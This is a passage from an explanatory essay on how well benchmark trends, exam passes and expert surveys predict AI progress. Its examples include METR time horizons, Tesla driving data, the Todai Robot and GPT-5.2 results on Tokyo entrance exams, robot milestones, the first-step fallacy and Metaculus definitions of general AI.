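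Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation, because it works best where a program can check the answer. If so, a trend in coding and mathematics may be a poor guide to skills that no program can score, such as choosing what to research next.

### Other kinds of task, from science questions to driving

In 2025, METR tested how far the software trend extends to other domains, using nine existing benchmarks for which it could find or estimate human times. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tests that require clicking through ordinary computer programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

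Progress was much slower in one entry that involves a machine moving through the physical world. METR used reports from owners and tracking apps to estimate how long Tesla's driving software could go before the human driver took over. It counted an hour without a takeover as success on an hour-long task. If drivers take over once every 100 minutes on average, and the risk is constant, the car has an even chance of going 69 minutes without a takeover. This horizon was doubling about every 20 months. At that rate it would become 8 times longer in five years, compared with about 33,000 times longer if it doubled every four months.

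The driving figures are rough, because owners may use the software mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. But a slow rate is plausible for physical work, where each additional hour of reliable operation involves rarer situations that engineers must collect or simulate.

METR's data also included RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, and METR used the length of each task's demonstration as the human time for that task. METR wrote that it would need results for individual tasks to find out whether the longer ones are harder for robots. This matters because a time horizon makes sense only if human time predicts difficulty. METR found that human time didn't predict difficulty for questions about videos, where models did nearly as well on long videos as on short ones.

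How long a task takes a person seems to be a bad measure of its difficulty for humanoid robots too. One robot has run for 50 minutes at record speed, while others fail at chores that a person finishes in half a minute. Running for longer wouldn't bring a robot closer to hanging up a shirt, so no single number of minutes could describe what these robots can do.

### Benchmark trends and real work

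Critics of the METR chart mostly object to what people infer from it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic because they rarely involve other people or penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts the point about realism and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. It also warns that its human times resemble those of a newcomer to a project, not someone who already knows the code.

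OpenAI's *Research acceleration* now allows a partial check. It estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success roughly tripled in each case, which equals one step in the table of exam scores above.

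In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes a much less favourable view of the same company's data. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. Forecasts that extend the METR trend using the Epoch Capabilities Index imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He says this gap is growing.

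Both accounts can be right. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. A line through two points is a crude fit, especially so far below two hours, but it suggests that agents have become much better at long tasks and not much more dependable on short ones. Dependability on short tasks matters more to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

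The pace can also change. In November 2026, METR reported that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. The disagreement matters for forecasts because help from AI could grow as models improve, while a company can't raise its spending at the same rate indefinitely.

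### The Tokyo entrance exam, 2011 to 2026

Japan has an unusually long record of attempts on one exam. In 2011 the National Institute of Informatics (NII) began the Todai Robot Project, named after the University of Tokyo's short name. The "robot" was mainly a computer program. The project aimed to score high on the national university entrance test by 2016 and pass the University of Tokyo's own exam in 2021, according to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013).

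In a 2016 mock of the national test, the program scored 525 points out of 950, 14 more than the year before, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016). That was better than the average student. Yet its standard score, which compares it with other candidates, fell slightly to 57.1 because the students had improved more. The University of Tokyo required about 80%, or 760 points. At 14 points a year, the program would have needed about another 17 years to reach that score.

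The institute gave up that November. Noriko Arai, a professor there, said AI was bad at questions that require a broad grasp of meaning (The Japan Times, 2016). This was a fair description of the programs of the time, but it didn't indicate how long the problem would last.

A Japanese company, LifePrompt, later gave the exam to language models, as reported in The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores*. ChatGPT running GPT-4 failed in 2024, and o1 passed in 2025. In 2026 GPT-5.2 scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam, 50 points more than the best successful candidate for the university's medical track. On the humanities exam it scored 452, against the best candidate's 434. Teachers from the cram school Kawai Juku marked the written answers. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, before candidates sat the exam, so the model couldn't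 have learned the answers in training.

A forecast extrapolated from the Todai Robot's scores would have been about eight years too pessimistic, because the breakthrough came from a different method, general training on text. Earlier scores contain no information about a method that nobody has tried. The results from 2024 onwards come from one line of models, but the first two are only a fail and a pass, which shows that progress was fast but not how fast.

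GPT-5.2 also had a weakness similar to the one Arai had described. It got full marks in mathematics and 90% in English, but only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history. Its high total doesn't show this weakness, so a forecast of when models will write good history essays would have to start from the 25%.

### An early medical pass

Little progress can follow even a genuine exam pass. In 2017, a system built by the Chinese company iFlytek and Tsinghua University scored 456 out of 600 on the written part of China's medical licensing exam, where the pass mark was 360.

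The system's developers had designed it for medical questions and trained it on medical material, so it was no use for exams in other professions, such as law or accountancy. GPT-4, which passed exams in all these fields, came more than five years later. People could correctly infer from the first pass that machines could answer such questions, but not when a general model would do so.

### What researchers expected robots to do first

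In 2016 the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. Grace and colleagues published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). For three physical tasks, the median forecasts were:

- **Early 2022** for folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee.
- **Late 2024** for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions with a general-purpose robot.
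- **Spring 2028** for a two-legged robot that beats the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets.

The running milestone came early. At the average speed of its half marathon in April 2026, Honor's Lightning would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run that distance. The robot fell once during the half marathon and had help getting up, so a strict judge might want to see it run 5 kilometres without falling or being helped.

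Laundry folding is taking robots longer than expected to master. They can fold clothes after targeted training, but may still do worse with unfamiliar garments. Some laboratory robots assemble particular LEGO structures, but assembling any set from printed instructions is much harder and seems beyond humanoids that struggled to hammer nails in August.

The researchers predicted running about two years too late and laundry folding at least four years too early. They also got the order wrong, which matters more for interpreting a milestone. If they had learned in 2016 that a humanoid would outrun people in 2026, they would presumably have concluded that robots would have been folding laundry for years by then. A milestone in one skill is little help in predicting when another will be reached, unless both depend on the same missing capability.

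Forecasts of general capability are even less stable. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. But respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to fully take over every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that the wording shaped the answers at least as much as the evidence did.

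### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that AI researchers since the 1950s had mistakenly treated each early success as the first step on a continuous path to human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed a version of this mistake as her first fallacy, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

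The 2017 medical system fits the description well. A robot's backflip also fits if someone treats it as a step towards housework, because more recordings of gymnasts won't teach a robot what to do when a plate slips.

Defenders of language models reply that sceptics have repeatedly declared a limit shortly before a new model passed it. Even people who expect rapid progress have guessed too low. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record in January was about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, half her year-end figure with ten months left. She didn't take the estimate literally because its uncertainty interval was wide, but she already considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

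Optimists have been wrong as well. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, predicted that models would complete software tasks that take people months by about now, according to Naam, though its writers have since revised their forecasts. The sceptics' bad record is a good reason to distrust the next claim that language models can't do something, but it isn't evidence that any particular milestone leads to the next.

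Whether an early success predicts later ones depends on whether the same method can produce them. Developers went from GPT-4's failure in Tokyo to GPT-5.2's top score with more training of broadly the same kind, which also improved the models' programming and their work for accountants. Dreyfus's argument is weak against a method like that, but much stronger against the Todai Robot, whose makers had run out of ways to raise its score, and against acrobatics as a route to dexterity.

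### Two forecasts, with and without a robot

Two questions on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, show how much a definition of general AI can depend on physical skill. Both require a single system to meet every condition on a list.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest | Passes a two-hour Turing test with questioners who try to expose it, using text, images and audio |
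| Knowledge and reasoning | Scores 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to, and matches the top quarter of students in SAT mathematics | Averages 90% on a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Other software task | Learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
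| Physical task | None | Assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions |
| Forecast in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The four years between the dates may reflect both the difficulty of robotics and the second question's much harder Turing test, which forecasters may doubt any company will bother to run. The model car looks like the hardest item on the second list, because a robot must handle many small parts it has never practised with and notice when one doesn't fit. Models already score very highly on the kinds of exam questions and programming problems the list requires.

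The first question has similar complications. A language model could be far more capable than the SAT requires and still fail to qualify because nobody has tested it on a video game from 1984 under the right conditions. The date when Metaculus settles either question will therefore depend partly on when somebody organises the tests, so a forecast of that date only loosely predicts what machines will be able to do.
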